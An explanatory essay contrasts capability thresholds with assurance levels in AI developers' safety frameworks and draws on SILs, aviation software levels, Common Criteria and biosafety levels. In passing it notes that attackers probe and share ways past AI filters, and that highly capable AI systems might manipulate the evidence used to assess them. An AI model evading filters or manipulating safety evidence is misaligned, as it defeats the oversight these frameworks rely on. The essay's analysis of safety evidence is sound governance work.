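# Capability thresholds and assurance levels in AI safety frameworks: how to tell them apart and what each promises

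## What capability thresholds and assurance levels measure

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability in an AI model. Once a model may have reached that level, its developer should apply stronger safeguards. An assurance level grades the strength of the evidence for a safety claim, or how rigorously people gathered and checked that evidence. The public usually sees both as short labels on an ordered scale, such as "High" or "Level 3", so they are easy to confuse. Someone who mistakes a high capability grade for a high assurance grade would take a warning about the model as a reason to believe its developer's claims.

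Capability thresholds come from safety frameworks. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety framework as a developer's plan for assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. It is a company-wide policy that covers all of the developer's "frontier" models, meaning its most capable general-purpose ones. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published their first frameworks in 2023. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, and that year sixteen companies promised to publish one before an international AI summit in 2025.

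### Why developers publish frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Until then, the company's confidence had rested mainly on its models being too weak to cause such harm. OpenAI acknowledged in the framework that this would soon no longer be true and that it would need safeguards it could rely on. A published plan lets outsiders see in advance what those safeguards should be and when they will be required.

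Developers also have other motives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary, and the company counts the pressure created by public goals among its past successes, because safety work otherwise has to compete with commercial work for people and money. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the argument that some protections do society little good unless every developer of comparable models adopts them. Legislation has since given developers another reason. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act.

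### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

Under a safety framework, if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer must have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's rules on biological and chemical weapons are an example.

OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of how a particular harm could happen and who would cause it, and then specifies the ability that would make the harm more likely. A model reaches the High threshold if it can give people with only basic technical training enough help to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI counts only "counterfactual" help, meaning what the model adds to the tools such people could have used in 2021. A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole production of a biological threat through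 connected equipment without human intervention.

OpenAI next runs each covered model through automated tests, having decided in advance which scores indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. The testers aim to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get from it. The results go into a Capabilities Report for an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, which weighs them along with other evidence and judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. A model's capability tier is the class that the developer assigns it using these thresholds.

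The tier then triggers safeguard requirements. OpenAI may not release a model at High until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and at Critical, safeguards must meet the same standard while the model is still in development. A separate Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, how well they work and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework, though OpenAI still classified a model under it the following month.

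Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, and defines each level as the minimal set of abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways. It also sets "alert thresholds" slightly lower, in case fast progress takes a model past a Critical Capability Level between tests. An April 2026 update to Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, announced Tracked Capability Levels for less extreme risks.

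By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was arguing that the whole industry should follow the same logic. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to progress past successive capability thresholds. It suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one basis for common thresholds. A threshold on such a scale could determine when safeguards are required, but showing that they work requires a separate scale.

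### Four things a level can grade

A level in an AI safety framework can measure a model's capability, the protections around the model, the strength of the evidence that those protections work, or the risk that remains with them in place.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds grade a model's abilities, such as being able to guide someone with an undergraduate degree through making a known pathogen. The grade describes what the model could do for a person who got past every safeguard, so adding or removing safeguards doesn't change it.

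A safeguard standard is the set or level of protections that a tier calls for. Google's security levels, for example, follow a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google adopted RAND's security goals and principles but not its lists of concrete measures, so each level is a goal, and someone still has to establish that the company's controls meet it. For a model that has reached the threshold "Cyber uplift level 1", Google recommends "Security level 2+", which may include background checks, dedicated teams to watch for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. The two numbers appear side by side in one table, but the first measures the model's capability and the second measures the security around it. Anthropic has changed what its own term, AI Safety Level, refers to.

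Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that a safety claim is true. Suppose a developer claims that a filter blocks all requests for weapon recipes. If the two engineers who built the filter spent an afternoon trying to fool it and failed, the claim has a little assurance. If hostile specialists tried for a month and failed, it has much more, even though the filter is the same. Assurance levels grade how much confidence the evidence justifies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits of developers. In older industries, Safety Integrity Levels tie the rigour required of a safety function to the danger it guards against.

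Residual risk is the risk that remains after accounting for safeguards. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues treat a system's risk as unacceptable if it has a yearly chance of at least one in ten million of causing an event that kills at least a thousand people. The developers' frameworks mostly use words such as "acceptable" instead of numbers.

Residual risk can change even if the model and its safeguards stay the same. For example, releasing a model to fifty trusted testers leaves less risk than releasing it to the public. Google also considers what other companies' models can do, reasoning that a new model adds little risk if the public can already use an equally capable one with weaker protections. Anthropic commits to analysing the remaining risk for each threat in absolute terms, and to acknowledging a significant risk even if its own contribution is small. Two developers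 could therefore report different residual risks for the same situation even if they agree on the facts.

### Three invented models

An invented example shows how far the grades can come apart. Three developers each release a model, under the names Alder, Birch and Cedar.

| Model | Capability tier | Listed safeguards | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | High | Refusal training, a filter on requests and answers, monitoring of accounts | The maker's own staff, one week |
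| Birch | High | The same three | Outside specialists with full access, five months |
| Cedar | Low | None beyond the maker's usual practice | The maker, one afternoon of automated questions about its abilities |

Suppose Alder's staff try 200 attacks on its safeguards, outside examiners try 20,000 on Birch's, and all of them fail. Both makers can truthfully say that testing found no way through, and both will print "High" above the same list of safeguards.

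The evidence is still very unequal. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 1.5% for Alder and 0.015% for Birch. If people later make 10,000 real attacks of the same kind, the test results are compatible with as many as about 150 successes against Alder and one or two against Birch.

Even this calculation is too favorable to Alder, because it assumes that the test attacks resemble real ones. Staff who built a filter tend to test it with the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Outsiders with full access can read the filter's code, study its logs and target what look like its weakest points, and over five months they can refine an attack that nearly worked. Alder may be exactly as safe as Birch, but nobody can tell, which is why their assurance differs even though they are in the same tier.

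Long testing does not automatically raise assurance. If the outsiders had broken through Birch's filter in the second month and the maker had released the model without fixing the filter, the five months of testing would have produced strong evidence that the safety claim was false.

Cedar fell below every threshold, so its maker owes the public no special safeguards. Google's framework likewise deems the risk acceptable if its assessment finds that a model has reached none of the thresholds, because such a model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. This classification depends on the ability test, and Cedar's lasted an afternoon. OpenAI regards any single round of capability testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may turn out to do, because users keep finding better ways to draw abilities out. A short test with weak methods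 gives a very low lower bound. If the classification is wrong, Cedar is the least protected of the three models because it has no special safeguards. OpenAI dropped the terms "low" and "medium" from its framework in 2025 because they had played no operational part, so it would give a model like Cedar no such label.

### Safety cases, and the assurance that a policy demands

Someone still has to explain why the results of Alder's week and Birch's five months support the conclusion that each model is safe enough to release, usually in a safety case. For Buhl and colleagues, a safety case sets out step by step, with evidence, why a system is safe enough for the particular setting in which it will operate. They divide it into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. For Birch, the objective might be that the risk of a mass-casualty attack stays below a stated figure. The argument would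 explain why the filter and the monitoring keep it there, and the evidence would be the outsiders' records. The scope would limit the conclusion to Birch as the company itself serves it, with monitoring switched on.

A framework applies to a whole company, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A safety case starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise, and a record of following good practices is not enough to meet that burden. Buhl and colleagues extend the burden to models like Cedar, so a developer that relies on thresholds must also justify where it set them and why a system below them is safe enough. Critics warn of a false sense of assurance where an adequate case is very hard to write or review, and Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works.

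Developers have nonetheless moved towards it. Once a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, Google requires a safety case in addition to its ordinary assessment of residual risk. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described such cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced them and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. However, safety cases vary in thoroughness, so the existence of one does not show how much assurance it gives.

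Required assurance is the strength of evidence that a standard or policy demands before a system may be used, while achieved assurance is the strength of the evidence that exists for a given system. Anthropic's policy, for example, states required assurance in words. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that any developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, it recommends that analyses of the threat from the AI systems themselves meet "very high evidentiary standards", partly because such systems might be able to manipulate the evidence. The required assurance therefore rises with the model's capability. These are recommendations for the whole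 industry, and Anthropic does not commit to following them unilaterally.

OpenAI's requirement is less specific. Its Safety Advisory Group must be confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 text objected that this phrase would serve equally well for any dangerous level of ability, and found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Judging by the wording, the objection seems fair. Alder and Birch share a tier, so they face the same requirement. If it is vague enough, a week of testing by Alder's own staff may satisfy it as readily as Birch's five months.

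In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that Astra, if suitably equipped, can discover new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, with no human directing it step by step. "Critical" describes the model's ability, and the framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at that threshold. As with the labels on Alder and Birch, a reader can't learn from the word alone what the safeguards are or how well anyone has shown that they work.

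## How older safety standards link danger to evidence

Engineers outside AI have spent decades working out how much evidence to require for a dangerous machine. Chemical plants, aircraft, secure computers and biological laboratories all have graded scales, and writers on AI safety have borrowed from several of them. The Safety Integrity Level (SIL) links danger to evidence in the most detail. It comes from IEC 61508, a standard for electronic safety systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission first published in 1998.

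Distrust of software was part of the background to IEC 61508. As Lundteigen recounts in *Functional Safety* (2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, plants before the 1980s ran their safety logic on simple electromechanical relays, whose behavior engineers could see and check. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted whether to use them for safety, because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until an unusual condition triggered it. IEC 61508 set out general rules for using these electronics safely, and standards bodies have since built more specific rules on it for industries such as oil, gas and chemicals.

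### Setting a Safety Integrity Level

A SIL applies to one safety function rather than to a whole piece of equipment. A safety function is a single protective action, such as closing a tank's inlet valve when the pressure rises too high. Analysts first imagine the tank without that protection and ask what could go wrong, how often, and with what consequences. In a common type of workshop, specialists go through a plant section by section, pairing guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure, to find dangerous deviations that the designers missed.

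They then compare the risk with what the plant's owner, its regulator or society will tolerate. The offshore oil and gas industry, for example, often sets the limit for losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, at once in 10,000 years.

In Lundteigen's example, pressure in a tank exceeds the design limit once every five years, or 0.2 times a year, and the tolerable rate for the resulting accident is once in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 times a year. The protection therefore has to make the accident 0.2 / 0.0001 = 2,000 times rarer than the overpressure. If a single safety function provides all of this reduction, it may fail at most once in every 2,000 times the plant needs it, a failure probability of 0.0005 per demand.

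The same relation in symbols is *h* = *d* × *PFD*, where *h* is the accident rate, *d* is the rate of demands on the function and *PFD* is its average probability of failure on demand. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reproduces text from the International Electrotechnical Commission, limits this formula to cases where the protection is adequately independent of the equipment it protects and of the ordinary control system. If one power cut can both raise the pressure and disable the shutdown valve, the demand and the failure occur together, and the formula gives an accident rate that is far too low.

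The analysts now read off the level. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives these bands:

| SIL | Average probability of failure per demand | Target risk reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to just under 0.1 | More than 10 times, up to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to just under 0.01 | More than 100 times, up to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to just under 0.001 | More than 1,000 times, up to 10,000 |
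| 4 | 0.00001 to just under 0.0001 | More than 10,000 times, up to 100,000 |

A probability of 0.0005 falls in the SIL 3 band. Lundteigen applies this scale to functions that a plant needs less than once a year. For functions used more often or continuously, the standard is based on dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 3 means fewer than one such failure in ten million hours.

The designers could also split the risk reduction between two systems. If a SIL 2 electronic function fails at most once in 100 demands and a separate, independent safety system fails at most once in 20, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. The electronic function is now SIL 2 instead of SIL 3, but the unprotected tank is as dangerous as before. A SIL therefore measures the share of risk reduction assigned to one function, and reading it as a danger rating for the plant will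 sometimes be wrong.

### Meeting the level

Nobody has built anything yet. The "SIL 3" in the specification requires the builders to meet a reliability target and to work with a prescribed degree of rigour.

They calculate reliability from failure rates and test intervals. For a single device, a standard approximation is *PFD* ≈ *λτ*/2, where *λ* is the hourly rate of dangerous failures that go unnoticed and *τ* is the number of hours between tests. On average such a failure happens halfway between two tests, so the device stays broken and undetected for half an interval. Suppose the function on Lundteigen's tank behaves like one device with a *λ* of one in ten million per hour, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its failure probability is then about 0.00044, which meets the target of 0.0005.

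Lundteigen points out that this calculation omits some types of failure and depends on uncertain data, models and assumptions about how well the tests work. A formula built on rates suits parts that wear out at random, but a mistake in the specification or a bug in the software is present in every copy from the first day and reappears whenever the conditions that trigger it return.

The standard deals with such faults by prescribing how people must work, with stricter rules at higher levels. Developers must document each step at all four levels, but the required effectiveness of the documentation rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. For software written from scratch, the standard makes no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 on systematically checking the error-prone parts of a programming language, but at SIL 3 and 4 it "highly recommends" the check, and a developer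 who leaves it out has to explain why. For hardware, under one of the standard's two routes, each part of a SIL 3 function must keep working after any one of its devices fails, and at SIL 4 it must keep working after two fail.

Prescribed rigour is partly a substitute for test evidence that nobody can collect in time. By the same 3/*n* rule as for Alder and Birch, showing that the function has a failure probability of 0.0005 takes about 6,000 demands without a failure. The tank produces one demand every five years, so this would take 30,000 years, or 30 years with pooled records from a thousand identical tanks. Engineers can simulate demands in a test rig, but these, like the test attacks on Alder, may not resemble the real ones.

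Independent assessors, often from an outside company, then review the work. They examine a sample of the main documents, question the people responsible and report what is missing. The process-industry version of the standard requires such a review before start-up and further ones during operation, perhaps every five years. Lundteigen says a review typically takes one or two people a few days to prepare and another day or two on site.

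### Required and achieved assurance

The tank's danger determines how much assurance is required. The tolerable accident rate sets how strong the owner's evidence must be, and how rigorous the methods for gathering it, before the owner relies on the function. The assurance achieved depends on what the builders, testers and assessors have done and found, so a specification can call for SIL 3 before anyone has tested the function.

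The assurance a plant requires and the assurance it has achieved can change independently. If a town grows up beside the plant, an accident would kill more people, so the owner may need a higher level of assurance even though the valves and test records are the same. If an audit finds that technicians signed for tests they never carried out, the required assurance stays the same but much of the achieved assurance is lost.

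Plant operators therefore have to keep comparing the two. They record failures, specialists work out which ones were dangerous, and the owner regularly recalculates the failure probability. Suppose the tank's records show that *λ* is twice what the designers assumed. The failure probability is then about 0.00088, and the accident rate is 0.2 × 0.00088, or roughly once in 5,700 years instead of the tolerable once in 10,000. The owner now has evidence that the original claim was false. Testing every six months would bring the probability back to 0.00044. Lundteigen warns that more frequent testing makes up for unreliable equipment without making it more reliable, so the owner should also consider replacing it.

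The higher failure probability of 0.00088 is still within the SIL 3 band, so someone who checked only the label would not notice that the accident rate was nearly twice what the owner had agreed to tolerate.

### Aircraft software

Aviation also bases the rigour it requires on the danger, but without giving the software a failure probability. Its main software standard is DO-178C, which the American aviation standards body RTCA published in 2011. Safety assessors first ask what would happen to the aircraft if the software went wrong. The worst credible effect determines the software level, which sets how many objectives the developers must meet and how many of those must be verified by someone other than the person who did the work.

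| Software level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Objectives | Objectives needing independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The testing rules show how the required rigour increases from Level C to Level A. Suppose a line of code permits reverse thrust if the aircraft is on the ground *and* the throttle is at idle. At Level C, the tests must run every statement, so one test in which both conditions hold is enough. Level B also requires a test in which the code does not permit reverse thrust. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. This takes three tests: one with both conditions met, one in the air with the throttle at idle, and one on the ground with the throttle open.

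*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) cites DO-178C, for flight software, and ISO 26262, for electronics in cars, as standards that can define how much assurance work a given level of risk deserves. A company that builds flight software does not have to decide this itself, and its competitors follow the same standard.

### Computer security separates the claim from the checking

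Computer security standards first rated a system's features and the evidence for them on a single scale, and later separated the two. In 1983 the US Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. Evaluators placed a system in one of seven classes, from D at the bottom through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1, based on both what it did and how thoroughly someone had established that it did so. A C2 system, for example, had to identify each user, control who could open which files and keep a record for auditors, and its makers had to supply the documentation and testing required for that class.

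Higher classes mostly required both more functions and better evidence. The exception was A1, the top class, which required the same functions as B3 and differed only in demanding formal, mathematical verification of the design. No class suited a buyer who wanted the modest functions of C2 with very strong evidence that they worked.

At the start of the 1990s, France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom drew up the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which graded a product's functions and assurance separately. A C2 rating under the American Orange Book corresponded roughly to function class F-C2 with assurance level E2. Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows 2000 Achieves Common Criteria Security Certification* (2002) notes that Microsoft's Windows NT had earned a C2 in the United States and an E3/F-C2 in Europe. Unlike the single American grade, the European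 rating showed that Windows NT had the functions of C2 but had been evaluated one level above what C2 usually implied.

The Common Criteria, an international standard that fifteen countries accepted by 2002, replaced both schemes and kept the separation. A Security Target states what a product should do and which threats it should withstand. It may follow a Protection Profile, a standard set of requirements for a type of product, such as operating systems. The Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, grades only how rigorously evaluators checked the product against its Security Target. EAL1 requires basic functional testing, EAL4 requires methodical design, testing and review, and EAL7 requires formal verification.

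Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after three years of work and millions of dollars. According to Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation*, the certificate covered three editions of the system, each with a particular service pack and one additional fix.

In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, the computer scientist Jonathan Shapiro told readers to look at the requirements before the grade. Windows had earned a respectable grade for the evidence that it met a very weak set of requirements, the Controlled Access Protection Profile. The profile assumes a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and requires protection against accidental or casual attempts to break in, but it expressly excludes determined attacks by hostile, well-funded people. In Shapiro's paraphrase, a buyer should not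 connect such a system to the internet, use it for email or install software from anyone less than completely trustworthy.

Shapiro also imagined a customer who needs a program that paints the screen black, and a vendor whose EAL4-certified program very reliably paints it red. The certificate may be sound, but the program is useless to that customer.

Barrett and colleagues explain the same separation with a weather forecast. "It will be sunny all day tomorrow" is a claim. If such forecasts have been right 19 times out of 20, the claim deserves 95% confidence. A developer can therefore make a strong safety claim with lower confidence, or a weaker claim with better support, as with the Windows certificate.

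Shapiro was building a rival operating system that he expected to reach EAL7, so he was not a neutral observer. He also overstated one objection when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all. The version of the Common Criteria then in force required evaluators to study part of the source code and search for vulnerabilities themselves. He conceded that the profile was the most complete one then available for operating systems, and that commercial Unix systems such as Linux were no better.

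In a later reply, *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Jarvis (2004) complained that people often overstate what an EAL means for a product's security. Jarvis added that Protection Profiles were optional and had not caught on as their promoters expected. This strengthens Shapiro's main point, because without a common profile, vendors can choose their own claims and may promise quite different things for products with the same EAL.

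The wording of official documents can also mislead. According to its own text, the Windows profile was suitable for environments with a "moderate" level of risk. Shapiro (2002) called that word "very unfortunate" in a mailing-list discussion, *Windows 2000 declared secure*, and blamed a kind of grade inflation. He argued that people who worked on the Common Criteria worried that assurance would look impossibly difficult, so they tended to describe the levels a little too generously.

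### Organisms and laboratories

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on biosafety levels, which outsiders easily confuse with risk groups. Risk groups classify organisms. Microbes in Risk Group 1 do not cause disease in healthy adults, while those in Risk Group 4 cause serious or fatal disease for which there is usually no vaccine or treatment. Biosafety levels, from BSL-1 to BSL-4, describe the working practices, equipment and building used to contain organisms. At BSL-3, air flows from the corridor into the laboratory so that germs do not drift out. At BSL-4, staff wear sealed suits or handle microbes inside sealed cabinets.

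An organism's risk group number often matches the biosafety level (BSL) at which laboratories handle it, but it doesn't have to. US guidelines place HIV in Risk Group 3, yet laboratories may test patients' blood samples for it at BSL-2. Staff who grow the virus in large volumes or concentrate it need BSL-3, because that work creates a different risk. A laboratory therefore uses the risk group as one input to its own risk assessment, which determines the containment.

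A capability tier is like a risk group, and a safeguard standard is like a biosafety level. Anthropic at first used one term, AI Safety Level, for both, so readers of its early documents could not rely on the distinction that biology makes between the two.

Neither biological scale grades evidence. A laboratory labelled BSL-3 may have a broken fan. US guidance requires staff to verify that a BSL-3 facility works as intended before they start work there, and at least once a year after that. The assurance comes from the records of those checks, which visitors rarely see.

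### How far AI tiers resemble SILs

Some researchers see a closer parallel with industrial safety. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls Google's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels a "potential analogue" of SILs. In both cases, someone identifies a danger in advance and uses it to determine what the safeguards must achieve. Barrett and colleagues read AI Safety Levels as a scale of how critical a system is to safety, and argue that safety claims about more critical systems require more confidence. A developer can reasonably stop gathering evidence sooner for less dangerous systems.

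They also expect the type of argument to change as models improve. A developer can argue that a weak model is unable to do the harm. For a stronger model, it has to argue that controls prevent the harm or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause it. Evidence for these two arguments is harder to obtain than evidence of inability, such as a failed attempt to build a weapon. The reading relies on Anthropic's original definition of AI Safety Levels, which classified models. Since October 2024 the levels have described only safeguards, so the reading now fits capability thresholds better.

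There is a good case for letting a system's danger class set the required assurance, because the harm from wrongly declaring a system safe depends on what it can do. Suppose such a declaration has a 1% chance of being wrong, and an error would lead to ten deaths with one system and ten thousand with another. The expected deaths are 0.1 and 100, so the developer of the more dangerous system would have to cut its chance of error a thousandfold to match the other. Aviation already applies this principle by assigning flight software a level based on severity alone. An AI framework could likewise attach a fixed list of tests, documents and independent checks to each capability tier. Anthropic's recommendation of "very high evidentiary standards" for models that could automate top research teams is a step toward this, though it lists no methods comparable to those in DO-178C.

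Aircraft software levels match capability tiers better than SILs do. Calculating a SIL requires a demand rate and a tolerable accident rate, but OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons depends on how much a model could help a novice, regardless of how many novices ask. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of one mass-casualty event in ten million years could serve as the tolerable rate, but without an estimate of how often people will seriously try to cause such an event, nobody can do the division that gave 0.0005 for the tank.

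A SIL also grades the function that shuts the valve, whereas a capability tier grades the model, which corresponds to the tank. The AI equivalent of a SIL would be a requirement on a safeguard, for instance that a filter let through no more than one in 2,000 serious attempts to obtain a weapon recipe, and that its builders demonstrate this by specified methods. A model's "High" rating can at most help determine that requirement.

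Even then, the arithmetic would suit accidents better than attacks. The hazard in a tank does not adapt to the shutdown valve. An attacker can search a filter for weaknesses, reuse a method that gets past it and share that method with others, so the failure rate under attack may suddenly jump from nearly zero to nearly one. The Common Criteria at least start from a description of the attackers that a product should withstand. Feakins and colleagues themselves note that safety arguments and security arguments have historically belonged to separate fields, despite efforts to combine them.

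The more basic limit is that a capability tier, even if it fixed the required assurance perfectly, would not show whether the developer had met it. The owner of the tank finds that out from test records, failure data and an independent review, and a customer of an AI developer would need the equivalents. Brundage and colleagues' proposed AI Assurance Levels address this need more directly than any capability tier because they grade what an outside audit has established.

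AI tiers also lack a shared standard. Feakins and colleagues observe that SILs tend to rest on industry standards, while AI developers set their levels under voluntary commitments. They propose agreed standards for the individual hazards that make up those levels. For now, according to Barrett and colleagues, each developer must decide for itself how much assurance is enough. An outside certifier can check two manufacturers of SIL 3 controllers against the same tables of recommended techniques, whereas two AI developers with similar thresholds can ask for quite different evidence.

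According to Lundteigen, the current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, does not permit AI in safety functions. An AI system's specification is only implicit in its training data, engineers cannot review its workings as they would ordinary code, and its behaviour may be hard to predict. In 2024, the international standards bodies published a technical report on possible ways to address these problems, and they are developing it into a formal standard.

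### Objections to SILs themselves

AI developers who copied SILs would also inherit some old disputes. IEC 61508 defines tolerable risk as what is acceptable in a given context, "based on the current values of society". RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, objects that the standard doesn't specify who accepts the risk or how anyone could determine those values. The calculation for the tank started from a tolerable rate of once in 10,000 years, so a disagreement about that figure is also a disagreement about the level, the reliability target and the required rigour. Feakins and colleagues raise a similar question about who decides which harms from AI are serious enough to count.

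The connection between rigour and reliability is also uncertain. Careful documentation and code analysis very probably reduce the number of bugs, but they don't show that software from a SIL 3 process will fail in fewer than one in 1,000 demands. Engineers sometimes argue circularly that a system is SIL 3 because they followed the process for SIL 3 systems. The problem would be worse for AI, because developers have far less experience of which practices prevent which failures. Barrett and colleagues found very high numerical confidence difficult to reach even for a small fragment of an AI safety case.

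The labels also cause confusion. People speak of a "SIL 3 valve" or "SIL 2 software", but the level properly belongs to a complete safety function, and a component can at most be suitable for use in a function at that level. In other standards, the strictest level is A for aircraft software but D on the automotive scale, which runs from A to D. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they think it unrealistic to build and maintain anything so reliable, yet many railway signalling functions depend on it.

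Feakins and colleagues acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs" but still think equivalent standards for AI would be worth developing. The strongest reason to agree with them is that the tank's analysts wrote down the figure of 0.0005 before anyone built the shutdown function, so later failures could prove the builders wrong. A developer that decides what evidence is sufficient only after seeing its test results avoids that risk.

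AI developers could collect data much faster than the tank's owner, because a widely used filter may be needed more times in a day than the shutdown valve is in a century. But failures of the filter can be harder to detect. The pressure gauge shows when the valve fails to close, while a harmful answer that the filter misses can look like any other conversation, so the developer may never know to count it as a failure.

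## Step one: find out what the label describes

A label in an AI safety framework may describe a model, the protections around it, or one way of offering it, such as release to the public. Headlines and announcements often leave this out, so readers have to look up the definition. Otherwise they can make the same mistake as engineers who speak of a "SIL 3 valve" and attach the level to the wrong thing.

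A quick check is to imagine a change and ask whether the label would still be correct. If a developer switches off the filter on its model's answers, a grade for the model's abilities stays the same, but a claim that the model has a certain level of protection becomes false. If the filter stays on but the developer withdraws the model from the public and offers it only to its own staff, a label that changes describes the deployment. A label that would change only after someone tested the safeguards harder is an assurance grade.

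The check works only with the right definition, and definitions change. Anthropic's term AI Safety Level (ASL) has had three meanings since 2023, so the reader also needs the date of the statement and the version of the policy in force that day.

### ASL in 2023: models and safeguards together

In Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, "ASL-3" could mean either a class of model with certain dangerous abilities or the safeguards that such a model needed. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) confirms both uses. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research institute GovAI, correctly describes the original ASLs as required mitigations but omits the first meaning. Readers need that meaning to understand the phrase "ASL-3 models" in an article from 2023.

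Using one number for both capability and assurance works as long as dangerous abilities develop together, which may not happen. A model could be good enough at chemistry to help with weapons but still be a poor AI researcher, and then no single number would fit it. Anthropic acknowledged in March 2025 that its thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

The early label also included a requirement for evidence. When Anthropic announced the policy, it had not yet written the ASL-4 measures, but it warned that they might require methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems. Its example was examining a model's internal workings closely enough to show that the model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. A developer could have installed every planned filter and lock and still fallen short of ASL-4, because nobody knew how to produce the evidence. The announcement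 described assurance that would be required in the future, which nobody had yet provided.

### October 2024: safeguards only

Version 2.0 of the policy, in force from 15 October 2024, restricted the term to groups of technical and operational safeguards. It introduced separate "Capability Thresholds" for dangerous abilities and "Required Safeguards" for the protections each threshold requires. Anthropic could then strengthen the protections relevant to one ability without moving the whole model into a new class.

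Each level combines a Deployment Standard, which guards against misuse by users, with a Security Standard, which guards against theft, especially of the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) paired thresholds and standards as follows, where "CBRN" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and "AI R&D" means AI research and development.

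| Threshold | Ability | Required safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use such weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and ASL-3 Security |
| CBRN-4 | Substantially strengthen weapons development in a moderately resourced state programme | ASL-4 Deployment and ASL-4 Security (expected) |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security, plus a written case that the risks from misaligned goals are acceptable |
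| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the rate at which AI systems scale up | At least ASL-4 Security, plus such a case (expected) |

The numbers of the capability thresholds do not always match those of the standards they require. A model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 Security, so a reader who saw the "4" and assumed ASL-4 would have thought Anthropic required more than it did. The phrase "an ASL-3 model" also became ambiguous, because it could mean a model with both ASL-3 standards or one with ASL-3 Security and only ASL-2 Deployment. The difference matters a good deal to someone worried about misuse by customers.

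"Is ASL-3" can also mean either that a model needs the safeguards or that it has them. Under version 2.2, if a model required ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic could not yet put in place, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime. A model can also have the safeguards without a finding that it needs them, as in May 2025, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, as a precaution. The Deployment Standard required Anthropic to evaluate whether the safeguards held up against persistent attempts at misuse, but the label doesn't include the result.

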